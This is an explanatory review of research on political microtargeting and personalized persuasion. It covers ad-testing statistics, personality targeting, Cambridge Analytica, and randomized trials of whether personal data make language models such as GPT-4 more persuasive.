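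Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, reviews an earlier analysis by Coppock and others of 27 survey experiments, in which age, gender, education, ideology, party and race made no difference to how far messages moved people. Coppock later argued that people from different groups are persuaded "in parallel", in the same direction and by the same amount. Druckman replies that the messages in such studies were general, not written for a particular kind of person, so similar effects are not very surprising. He also notes that the studies usually covered only basic demographic and political traits and left out most identities, motivations and concerns.

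Druckman calls political targeting "remarkably understudied". He counts a message as targeted only if its content, source or setting matches some feature of the recipient, so sending a general reminder to likely supporters does not qualify. He found barely any research that met this definition from before about 2013, and only scattered papers since, with mixed results. In one study, Spanish-language ads raised support for candidates among bilingual voters but lowered it among people who spoke only English, compared with identical ads in English, so the better ad depended on the viewer. Another study found that appeals to groups such as Latinos or born-again Christians did little to persuade members of the group and put off others who saw them. Matching ads to introverts and extroverts worked in two experiments, while matching messages about Brexit to other personality traits mostly failed.

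*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* similarly criticizes research on digital platforms for mostly reporting average effects and often neglecting the groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment that found no average effect on turnout but found effects in particular subgroups. Such findings deserve some caution because a researcher who checks enough subgroups will usually find one that stands out by chance.

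Other traits do seem to matter in behavioral science more broadly. *Exposing omitted moderators* reports five studies, with more than 11,000 respondents, that measured traits most studies leave out, such as attentiveness and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The effects of common behavioral interventions varied substantially. But an attentive person may respond more to every message. In that case, measuring attentiveness would help a campaign decide whom to reach but not which message to show them.

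Stronger evidence of an interaction comes from online shopping. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, asked 179 students to rate science-fiction novels. Some books came with an appeal to popularity (such as "Over a million copies sold!"), expert authority or scarcity. Appeals to popularity raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect was negative for 41 percent of the students. The researchers think 41 percent is too high because the individual estimates were noisy, though the negative effect was statistically significant for 13 percent. Some students responded well to one kind of appeal and badly to another, so they differed in more than how easy they were to persuade. The differences were similar in a second experiment, with 70 students over three weekly sessions, so passing moods could not explain most of them.

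Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of this variation. In the formula, σc was large but *r*² was small, at least for that kind of data. A shop that records how each customer reacted to earlier appeals might predict much more. It is unclear how far these findings apply to politics, because students rating unfamiliar novels probably have weaker opinions than voters judging a presidential candidate. *Persuasion for Good* (2019), which studied human persuaders to build a persuasive chatbot, also found that the effects of their strategies depended on the listener's personality, values and decision style. It warned against reading too much into this because the dataset was small.

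Researchers can't easily tell how much of the interaction a dataset misses. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) defines the share of the variation in an effect that known traits explain, much like *r*² here. An experiment can estimate the explained part directly but can only put bounds on the rest, because nobody can both see and not see the same message at once. *Response heterogeneity*, which covers psychiatry and chronic pain, describes getting around this by giving each patient both the treatment and a placebo more than once. Such trials are rare, and they work only if the treatment wears off completely in between. This is hard to achieve with persuasion, because people can't go back to not having heard an argument. Kaptein and Eckles partly avoided the problem by using a different book each time.

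### Why interactions need so many people

A campaign has to measure an interaction before it can use it, and this usually takes far more people than measuring an average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains why by comparing a treatment with a control, and the same arithmetic applies to comparing two ads.

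Suppose a campaign randomly shows ad A or ad B to each of *N* voters, half of them renters and half owners, and their answers have a standard deviation of *s*. The overall difference between the ads, called the main effect, is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 people each, so its standard error is 2*s*/√*N*. To learn whether renters and owners respond differently to the ads, the campaign has to measure the difference between the ads within each group and subtract one from the other. This involves four averages of *N*/4 people each, which doubles the standard error to 4*s*/√*N*.

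If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the campaign has to detect an effect half the size with twice the standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up this factor of four takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

If answers have a standard deviation of 50 points, the noisiest case, a campaign needs about 20,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two ads. For the same chance of detecting that the difference is 1 point larger among renters than among owners, it needs about 314,000 people, more than half the number who took part in all the tests in Swayable's archive. With only 20,000, the campaign has about a 10 percent chance of detecting this 1-point gap, and significant results will overestimate its size more than threefold on average.

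The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction. If the interaction is as large as the main effect, the factor is 4, and if it is twice as large, the interaction and the main effect need equal samples. In a table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, halving the interaction from 0.3 to 0.15 standard deviations raises the sample needed to detect it from 2,656 to 10,624 people. According to the abstract of *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, interactions are often modest in size, and the size to expect depends on their shape.

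Targeting different ads to different groups helps only if the better ad differs between groups. An interaction half the size of the main effect would not change the campaign's choice. If ad A beats ad B by 2.5 points among renters and by 1.5 among owners, everyone should see ad A. Ad B becomes the better choice for one group only if the interaction is more than twice the main effect. By Gelman's arithmetic, detecting an interaction that large takes no more people than detecting the main effect.

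A campaign that already knew which trait divided its audience might therefore need only an ordinary test, but campaigns usually have to search for that trait. With ten ads and eight types of voter, showing each ad to 1,000 voters of each type takes 80,000 respondents. At $2.50 a person, this costs $200,000, eight times as much as testing each ad on 1,000 voters regardless of type. As Li and Brunskill point out, a personalized policy based on too little data can do worse than a single message for everyone, although the best possible personalized policy never does.

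Very large companies face the same problem. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (Koch, Chou and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Harvard and Netflix, reports that even with millions of users, the effects of most changes to a digital product are small relative to the measurement error. The paper considers a company that divides its users into ever finer groups and decides for each group whether to make a change. If the company can't learn anything about one group's response from another's, adding users in new groups doesn't help, because each new group has its own unknown effect. No method can then guarantee a policy close to the best personalized one. In the worst case, the average loss per user stays at about 0.17 times the standard error of a single group's estimate.

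The problem becomes easier if similar people respond similarly, because the company can then estimate each group's response partly from the responses of similar groups. Every additional trait makes this harder, since people who are alike in one respect differ in others. In the most favorable case that Koch and colleagues' theory covers, halving the guaranteed limit on the loss takes 8 times as many users when the company uses one trait, and 256 times as many when it uses six. In two large Netflix experiments, personalized policies that pooled data in this way did better than giving everyone the same version. Both tested a digital product, so they show that the method can work with enough data, but not how much it would improve political messages.

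*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* discusses a similar method in medicine, for trials that repeatedly switch a single patient between two treatments. The best prediction for a patient is a weighted average of that patient's own past results and other patients' results. With no past results, the prediction comes entirely from other patients, who hardly matter once the patient's own history is very long. A campaign that knows only a voter's age, party and income has almost no such history, so it has to predict that voter's response almost entirely from how other people responded.

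## Do targeted messages beat the single best message?

Studies of targeting reach different conclusions partly because they compare it with different alternatives. In the invented campaign with ten ads, showing ad B to renters and ad C to owners raised average support by 4.5 points. How much of that increase is due to targeting depends on what the campaign would have done instead.

| Alternative | Effect of the alternative | Gain from targeting |
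|---|---|---|
| Each voter sees one of the ten ads at random | 2 points | 2.5 points |
| Renters see ad C and owners see ad B | 0 points | 4.5 points |
| Everyone sees ad A, the best single ad | 3 points | 1.5 points |

The last row applies to a campaign that already tests its ads and is deciding whether to collect voter data too. The top row applies to a campaign that would otherwise choose its ads blindly. Hardly any campaign would mismatch its ads on purpose, as in the middle row, but psychologists often use this comparison because it shows most clearly whether a trait affects how people respond.

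### Compared with a random ad

The 8.7-point gain that Jacobs-Harukawa found just before the 2020 election was over random ads. Of the five ads, all from the Trump campaign, one told viewers that Clinton and Biden were mocking them, another warned that Biden would take people's guns, and another accused him of neglecting veterans. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) explains in a supplement to the study that the ads had to be clearly tailored to different audiences, with none likely to do better than all the others.

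These conditions strongly favor targeting, since testing to find the single best ad adds little when the ads are about equally strong. This makes it more believable that matching explained the result. But a campaign with one outstanding ad, or with five ads that appeal to the same people, should expect a smaller gain from targeting.

The model used nine facts about each person, including age, race, income, party and interest in the news. Across all respondents, its choices did no better than random ones on any outcome. The gain appeared only among the 586 people with no party who had not yet voted. Their intention to vote for Biden also fell by 7.1 points. When Jacobs-Harukawa included people with no party who had already voted, the effect on dislike shrank to 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.1 to 10.7. That smaller effect was not statistically significant under other measures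 of dislike.

The estimates are also suspiciously large. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, the average ad in the 2020 presidential race moved vote choice by 0.8 points compared with no political ad at all. A 7.1-point shift from swapping one political ad for another would be about nine times as large. People with no party may be easier to persuade, but an estimate based on 586 of them is also imprecise. If they were divided between the two stages in the same proportions as the whole sample, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. An estimate this imprecise is usually statistically significant only if it overstates the true effect.

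Jacobs-Harukawa calculated that a 7.1-point drop among unaligned voters could have changed the 2020 result in Arizona, where 35.1 percent of voters were registered as unaligned and Biden won by 0.3 points. The calculation leaves out how quickly the effect would fade and assumes that the campaign would otherwise have assigned its ads at random.

### Compared with a mismatched ad

Personality targeting owes much of its reputation to Cambridge Analytica, which adopted a method that began as an academic project. Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell built a Facebook app that gave people a personality questionnaire and asked for access to their "likes", and they used about 3 million profiles to learn which likes went with which traits. According to Stanford's business school, Cambridge Analytica's founders applied similar techniques to politics. They also secretly collected the Facebook activity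 of tens of millions of people whose only connection to the firm's own app was a friend who had used it.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, describe how Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed the firm had moved voters between candidates by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. They think the firm's claims were probably exaggerated and that its real impact is hard to determine. The firm closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations. A British parliamentary committee called this kind of targeting "more invasive than obviously false information", a judgment about the practice rather than its effect on votes. The UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used widely available methods and that some people inside it doubted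 the accuracy of its predictions.

Research by Kosinski and Stillwell showed that a computer with 300 of a person's likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can. But knowing a voter's personality helps a campaign only if its ads work differently on people with different personalities.

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three field studies of personality-targeted ads, which reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used likes associated with each trait. According to a British Psychological Society summary, ads that matched people's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ads.

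A gain over mismatched ads can be converted into a limit on the gain over a single ad. Suppose half the audience are extroverts and half are introverts, and the advertiser has one ad for each. Let *M* be the average effect when everyone sees the ad that fits them, and *U* the average effect when everyone sees the other one. An advertiser who shows a single ad to everybody matches half the audience and mismatches the other half. Averaged over the two ads, the effect of doing this is (*M* + *U*)/2. If one ad is better than the other by *D* across the whole audience, its effect is *D*/2 above that average, which leaves

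gain over the better ad = (*M* − *U*)/2 − *D*/2

Matching can therefore add at most half the gap between matched and mismatched ads. If *D* equals the gap, matching adds nothing, and if *D* is larger, the advertiser does better to show everyone the stronger ad.

Suppose mismatched ads bring in 100 purchases and matched ads bring in 150. Showing everyone the single best ad would bring in at least 125, so matching would add at most 20 percent. For clicks, the 40 percent gain becomes at most 17 percent. Gains of that size would still be valuable to a shop, but they are less than half the headline figures.

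One of the three studies did compare a tailored ad with an ordinary one, both for a puzzle game. The ordinary ad promised "intense action and brain-bending puzzles". The ad written for introverts was 1.3 times as likely to get a click and 1.2 times as likely to lead to a purchase. It may have done better because it suited introverts, or because it was a better ad for anyone. To find out which, an advertiser would have to show both ads to extroverts too.

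Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in 2018. An advertiser chooses an audience on Facebook, but Facebook's software selects which members see the ad, favoring those likely to respond. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people. If the software showed the matched ad to keener shoppers, that ad would sell more even if its wording made no difference. Matz and her coauthors replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results.

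The reply is somewhat convincing, because the software would have had to favor the matched ads repeatedly, across different products and traits. But delivery software can react to an ad's content and to early clicks, so it could enlarge a real matching effect even if it could not create one. The studies are reasonable evidence that matching can affect what people buy, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

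Simchon and colleagues avoided the delivery problem by choosing which ads each participant saw. They studied political ads and one trait, openness to experience, which is the tendency to seek out new experiences. They took ten ads from a set of 1,552 that had run on Facebook in the UK, and used a language model to score how much each ad's text should appeal to open people. Participants rated how persuasive they found every ad on a scale from 1 to 5 and completed a personality questionnaire. The researchers measured the mismatch between a participant and an ad as the distance between their openness scores, in standard deviations.

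Each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points among 440 participants (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.09) and by 0.08 in a replication with about 800 (0.07 to 0.10). The researchers then used two OpenAI models to rewrite ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The effect was 0.03 with ChatGPT (0.02 to 0.04) and 0.01 with the older GPT-3, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

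If two ads had openness scores one standard deviation above and below average, and the people who saw them had the same two scores, matched and mismatched ads would differ by two standard deviations of mismatch. At the larger of the two estimates, that is 0.16 points on the rating scale. Even under ideal conditions, showing each person the matching ad would beat the better single ad by at most half of that, or 0.08 points. For the ads that ChatGPT rewrote, the limit is 0.03 points.

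The real gain could easily be zero for the original ads. Simchon and colleagues gave every ad its own baseline rating, which removed differences in general strength from the matching effect. That is a sensible way to isolate matching, but a campaign can use those differences by airing its strongest ad. Stafford's reanalysis of the data found that ratings differed more between ads than with matching, so *D* in the formula may well be larger than the gap. Matching is more likely to help when a campaign has a language model write two versions of its strongest ad, since the versions should be similar in general strength.

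Simchon and colleagues describe the effects as small but argue that they could matter in a large population. In a simulation, going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match persuaded an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. The simulation counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad rose above the middle of the scale, whether or not their opinion of a party or policy changed.

Researchers disagree about how much people's ratings of an ad's persuasiveness reveal about its actual effect. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which self-reported persuasion had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, so the ratings account for about 17 percent of the variation in those outcomes. Critics reply that the highest-rated ads need not change the most minds, even if people who like an ad tend to agree with it more. A later study of ads against vaping supports using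 ratings, since the ads that people rated as more persuasive had made them less inclined to vape when researchers checked much later.

### Warnings about personality targeting

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, to test whether people could resist personality targeting if they knew about it. Each person saw fifteen real political ads, ten that matched their level of openness and five that did not. Five of the matched ads came with a popup that warned of possible microtargeting and stayed on the screen until the person closed it.

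People rated the matched ads as more persuasive in all three studies, and the popup warning made no meaningful difference. After the first study, the researchers changed the design to make the warning more likely to work. They told participants that a browser extension had compared the ad's text with their personality test, and they checked that participants understood the instructions. They also left out government health ads, because a warning might wrongly make those look suspicious. The last study used people who had never taken part in the team's earlier experiments. Each study had at least a 94 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent fall in persuasiveness, so small samples are unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

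The advantage that remained despite the warnings was again over mismatched ads. The researchers also chose only people in the top or bottom 30 percent for openness, which makes the gap larger than it would be across the whole population. The warning told people that an ad's style might suit them, which they may not have minded. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which ads became much less effective once people learned that advertisers had used data about them in ways they found unacceptable, such as without consent.

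### When the wrong message does harm

Matched messages can also outperform mismatched ones because the mismatched ones put people off. Druckman reviews several political examples. In one study, White Democrats became less supportive of their party after learning that it was reaching out to Latinos. In another, a candidate who justified a tax policy on grounds of fairness gained little among people who already agreed with the policy and lost support among those who didn't. When researchers compare matched with mismatched messages, that loss adds to the measured benefit of matching, even though a campaign could also avoid it by using neither message.

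Matching also fails fairly often. Researchers found that conservatives did not become more supportive of climate policies when the argument drew on religious morality or economic efficiency. Candidates can even gain support by appealing to values associated with the other side, as when Republicans make arguments about equality. But matching did help in an experiment Druckman describes, which first encouraged each Republican participant to care about accuracy, party loyalty or moral values. A message about climate change then worked better when it matched what the experiment had encouraged.

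Simchon and colleagues place more weight on a meta-analysis of 702 tests that matched messages to people's motivations. The average effect was a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations, which is roughly seven times the effect of the average 2018 ad in Hewitt and colleagues' archive. The meta-analysis is good evidence that fit matters in many areas of persuasion. But it measures how much better a message does when it fits, while a campaign needs to know how the fitted message compares with the strongest one it could send to everybody.

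### Compared with the best single message

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) directly compared targeted messages with the single best message. In 2022, they ran survey experiments on the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. MIT News and Druckman describe the study's method.

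More than 23,000 people took part in the first phase. A control group read basic information about a policy, and everyone else watched one video ad about it. The 26 messages used different kinds of argument, such as appeals to values or expert opinion. The researchers used the results to pick the message that worked best overall and to train a model to predict which message would work best on people with particular traits. The traits included age, gender, party, ideology and moral values, and each version of the model used one to four of them.

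In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 new people to one of four groups: a control group, or a group that saw a random ad, the best single ad from the first phase, or the ad the model chose for them. Measuring the ads again on new people avoided the winner's curse, which makes the results more trustworthy.

The targeted ads were about 70 percent more persuasive than the best single ad and about 200 percent more persuasive than a random one. If a random ad had an effect of 1 point, the best single ad would have an effect of about 1.8 points and the targeted ads 3, so testing would add 0.8 points and targeting another 1.2. Under the formula from the last section, this would require the predictable differences between people to be about 2.4 times as large as the general differences between ads. The 2016 presidential ads showed a very different pattern, with Democrats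 and Republicans responding by similar amounts.

The kind of message may explain the difference. A presidential ad mostly tells people about a candidate they already know. An ad for an immigration bill can argue from compassion, economic growth or border security, and these arguments may appeal to different voters. But the benefit of targeting varied substantially between the two policies, so a campaign on a third issue could not rely on the 70 percent figure.

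Targeting by one trait, such as party, worked as well as targeting by several. This may be because party captures most of what can be predicted about how people respond to political arguments. Also, with 26 messages and about 23,000 people, fewer than 900 people saw each message, so a model that splits them by party, age and moral values has very few people of each type to learn from.

The study could have missed a small benefit from the extra traits, so it is better evidence against a large benefit than against any benefit at all. If the 5,000 people were spread evenly over two policies and four groups, each group would contain about 625 people per policy. The difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of nearly 0.06 standard deviations, about as large as the effect of an average 2018 campaign ad. Adjusting for people's other answers would reduce that error, but comparing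 targeting by one trait with targeting by four requires dividing the targeted group again, which would increase it.

In a second experiment, the messages covered many different issues, and the model chose which issue to raise with each person based on traits such as political knowledge, race and education. Druckman reports that targeting did no better here than the best single message, possibly because minds are much easier to change on some issues than on others, so the same message was the best choice for most people.

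### A broad climate message against individual ones

A British study tried much finer targeting and found that it did worse than a general message. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) built climate messages out of parts. Each message could open with a positive or negative tone, promise security or jobs, and propose a ban, a tax, public investment or a tax incentive in each of five areas, such as transport and housing. This gave thousands of possible messages. In the study, nano-targeting means choosing every part to suit the individual.

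In March 2025, a representative sample of UK adults each saw four pairs of randomly assembled messages and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Using these choices, the researchers combined the most popular option for each part into one message for everybody, which stressed energy security and offered investment and tax incentives. They also trained a model on the choices to predict which combination each individual would like.

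They then tested both approaches on a separate sample, measuring support for net zero policies, which aim to cut a country's emissions until it removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The general message raised support from 42 percent in the control group to 52 percent. The individually fitted messages beat it only among people who already favored climate action. The researchers had no obvious reason to expect this result, and *Communicating Net Zero*, a conference abstract for the project, cites Tappin and colleagues among the evidence that microtargeting can bring "important persuasion advantages".

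The design favored the general message in two ways. First, the researchers could improve it part by part, so it was probably better than any message they would have found by testing a short list. Second, estimating the average popularity of a tax incentive takes far less data than predicting who will like it, and each person had made only four choices. A model with more data on each person might have done better. The training data also recorded which message people preferred, and a person can prefer one message to another without either changing their mind.

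Sorace and colleagues did find one use for fine targeting. Messages that the model predicted people would dislike lowered support by more than well-matched messages raised it. The researchers worry that this favors campaigns against a policy. An opponent of net zero could show each voter the climate measure that voter likes least. A single message could not do this as well if voters dislike different measures.

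### How many traits are worth having?

The evidence from politics suggests that a campaign can get most of the gain from targeting by using one broad trait, but this may not hold elsewhere. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimated how well different messages would persuade shoppers to choose efficient light bulbs. The best uniform message, about energy independence, led to an average energy intensity of 1.88, where lower is better. Choosing messages by the twenty most useful traits lowered it to 1.84, which by the paper's conversion means at least 2 percent less energy use. Most of this benefit disappeared when only the ten most useful traits were used, with targeting reaching 1.86 against 1.87 for the uniform message.

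These figures come from rerunning a statistical model with fewer traits, not from testing the targeted messages on a new group of shoppers, so they are weaker evidence than Tappin and colleagues' second phase. Still, shoppers' reactions to light bulb messages may depend on many small habits and circumstances, while a voter's party already summarizes many political opinions.

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review of research on language models and politics, states that microtargeted messages are rarely more effective than the single most persuasive message. This seems right about what a campaign should expect from detailed profiles, but it is too strong as a general rule about targeting. Only a handful of studies have made that comparison, and Tappin and colleagues' first experiment found that targeting had a large advantage over a tested best message. The term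 "best message" also varies in meaning. Hackenburg and Margetts use it for a message that GPT-4 wrote without personal data, rather than the message that performed best in a test.

Tappin and colleagues' results deserve the most weight because they combine random assignment, new participants and the right benchmark. They suggest that a campaign arguing for a single policy should test its ads separately on Democrats and Republicans before paying for anything more elaborate. If the same ad works best with both, the campaign has no reason to target by party. If different ads do, it can target them by party, which is listed on the public voter register in many US states. The case for also targeting by personality is much weaker, because the measured effects are small even against mismatched ads and shrink by at least half against the better single ad.

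## Does giving a language model personal data make it more persuasive?

Most of the targeted messages in the last section came from a fixed set. Since 2023, researchers have also tested whether personal data make a language model more persuasive, using randomized trials in which the model writes a new message for each person or argues with them directly.

### What the model receives and what to compare it with

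Participants in these trials first fill in a survey. A program then copies some of their answers into the prompt, the text a model is given before it replies. In their trial, Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, a prompt listing up to nine attributes of "Person X" and asked for an argument of about 200 words that would persuade this person to accept a certain position. They also instructed the model to let the attributes guide its arguments, tone and style but never to mention them, because voters tend to disapprove of being targeted. The participant read the argument and answered five questions about the issue.

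The measured effect of personal data depends heavily on the comparison, as it does with targeted ads. Comparing the model with a human opponent tests whether it argues better than a person, which could be true for many reasons besides the data. Some trials give the same model the wrong data, which can make the right data look more useful than they are, as a mismatched ad can in ad studies. To isolate the value of the data, researchers have to compare the same model with and without them on the same task.

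In that comparison, the prompt with data usually also includes an instruction to tailor the message, so a trial measures the combined effect of the data and the instruction. In a conversation, a model without a profile also gets information about the person from what they write, so the trial measures only what the profile adds to what people reveal anyway.

### Two trials that found little

Hackenburg and Margetts recruited 8,587 people in the United States. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one message on one of four issues. GPT-4 wrote each message using the reader's real attributes, wrong attributes, or none. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people toward the position it argued for.

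| Issue | Correct data | No data | Wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, messages based on correct personal data were 1.4 points less persuasive than messages written without any. The difference was not statistically significant, and the reported p-value implies a 95 percent interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. The trial could therefore have missed a small benefit from personal data, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the 70 percent advantage that Tappin and colleagues found for targeted ads, which would have been more than 4 points here.

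On two of the issues, China and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the untailored ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have modeled the beliefs of particular groups poorly. Its training on human ratings may also have led it to reduce a varied group, such as Democrats, to its most common opinion. A message aimed at that stereotype could irritate a Democrat who doesn't fit it.

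Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools handle political topics. GPT-4 tried to change each person's view in one of four ways: writing a generic message, writing a message tailored to the person's background, arguing with them over six turns, or interviewing them for six turns to draw out their own reasons for changing their mind. Most treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The interview was often the weakest, and neither the tailored message nor the argument clearly beat the generic message.

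The researchers estimate that they could have detected differences of more than about 1.5 points. Their experiments test conversation less directly than tailoring, because the model that argued over six turns also had information about the person's background. If conversation had done better, that information could have been the reason, but the two together brought no clear gain.

Argyle and colleagues also used another model to reduce each of GPT-4's messages to a one-sentence summary of its main argument, then mapped how similar the summaries were. Tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments. If the best argument for a position is much the same for everyone, a good persuader would do this. It could also mean that GPT-4 did little with the personal data beyond adjusting the wording.

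### The debate trial and its correction

The best-known evidence that personal data help comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In this trial, 900 people in the United States debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debate lasted about ten minutes, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant a side. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents of each kind received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers prompted GPT-4 to use this information "astutely".

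*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint with 820 participants, measured how much people agreed with their opponent's side after a debate, adjusting for their earlier views. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.7 percent compared with a human opponent who had no data. The published version put the increase at 81.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 26.0 to 160.7 percent.

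Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40 percent of people agreed with a human opponent after a debate, the odds would be 40 to 60, and raising them by 81.2 percent would raise agreement to about 55 percent. The paper also described the result as GPT-4 with data being more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time when the two were not equally persuasive.

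Publicity for the trial credited much of this advantage to the data. In *AI's new power of persuasion*, a news item from EPFL, the Swiss university where some of the researchers worked, coauthor Robert West called the combination of Facebook likes and a language model "Cambridge Analytica on steroids". But the 81 percent figure also includes every other way in which GPT-4 argued better than the average participant. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 percent higher than a human's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fact that only the version with data significantly beat humans doesn't show that the data made GPT-4 persuasive, because one estimate can be significant and another not, even when the two don't differ significantly from each other.

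Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 compares GPT-4 with data directly to GPT-4 without. The result is 1.487, so the odds were 48.7 percent higher with the data. The 2025 paper reported that this difference was significant, with a p-value of 0.04, and concluded that GPT-4 with data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (September 2026) reported that they had made a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the 95 percent interval runs from 2.9 percent lower odds to 127.6 percent higher. They say that this comparison alone cannot "conclusively establish" an advantage from personalization.

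A change from 0.04 to 0.07 is small, and the best estimate still favors personalization. The conversion behind the 64.4 percent figure implies that GPT-4 with data would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without data in about 60 percent of the cases where they differed, with an interval from 49 to 69 percent. The trial had only 150 debates in each condition, which was too few to settle the question even before the correction. It gives some reason to expect a benefit but leaves its size very uncertain.

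The debate format also makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. People tended to become more convinced of the side they had to argue for, except when they debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data. Part of the data's effect may therefore have been to stop people from talking themselves into their assigned position, which is less relevant when someone reads an ad. The researchers found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's texts with and without the data. They suspect that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, but they haven't established this.

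### Donations, flood barriers and modified food

Later trials went beyond political arguments. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six social media posts from cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Humans wrote half of the posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with a different profile, such as a young left-wing woman when the reader was an older right-wing man.

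In the first study, with 658 people, the personalized posts raised no more money than the generic ones, and the mismatched posts raised the least. In the second study, with 642 people, personalized posts received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for mismatched ones.

The second study provides little evidence about whether personalization makes language models more persuasive. Its apparent success for personalization comes from figures that combine posts by GPT-4.5 and by people. The GPT-4.5 posts were the same as in the first study, but the human writers changed from students trained in behavioral science to members of the public writing for people like themselves. Readers rated GPT-4.5's personalized posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its generic posts 4.94, and its mismatched posts 4.55. All six posts also competed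 for the same 10 cents, so a personalized appeal could gain money that would otherwise have gone to another charity on the page.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, gave a chatbot much more personal data. Their 266 participants supplied demographic facts, a one-sentence self-description, measures of two psychological traits, answers to several opinion questions and a written argument for their own view. They then read a fixed statement against that view or debated GPT-4o, either with or without access to their profile. On a five-point scale, the chatbot without the profile changed opinions by 0.12 points more than the statement did, and the chatbot with the profile by 0.18 points more. Neither effect was significant, and the gap between them was tiny compared with the margin of error. The measure also counted movement in either direction, so some of this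 change may have been away from the chatbot's position.

The chatbots' stated positions changed far more than the participants' did, moving by 1.2 points without the profile and by about 1.5 with it, mostly toward the participant's view. If a profile makes a model shift further toward the person's view, that could offset some of the persuasive benefit of knowing the person, although the trial was too small to establish that the profile caused the difference.

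In one trial, personalizing an assistant's explanations made it less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city whose experts wanted to set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but it told some participants that it would explain things in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, and used analogies to match.

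When the assistant's tone was neutral, tailoring reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. A warm tone, with praise and emojis, did the same. An assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as one that was neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments, because they made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. Tailoring had no detectable effect on whether people changed their decision. With every version of the assistant, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

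This trial tested one crude kind of tailoring, in which the assistant openly mentioned the person's background but couldn't choose different arguments for different people. It is good evidence that a personal framing can fail to make an assistant more persuasive, but weaker evidence about a model that can choose its arguments.

Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, gave the model more freedom. In China, 813 people discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3. One version of the chatbot had no personal data, and the others were given the person's demographics, their perception of the food's risks, or both. All four versions improved people's attitudes and their willingness to eat the food. Only the version with both kinds of data did better than the one with none, mainly among people who already had a positive view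 of the risks. With three personalized versions and several kinds of participant to compare, one success could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, it was weakest among skeptics, whom a campaign would most want to persuade.

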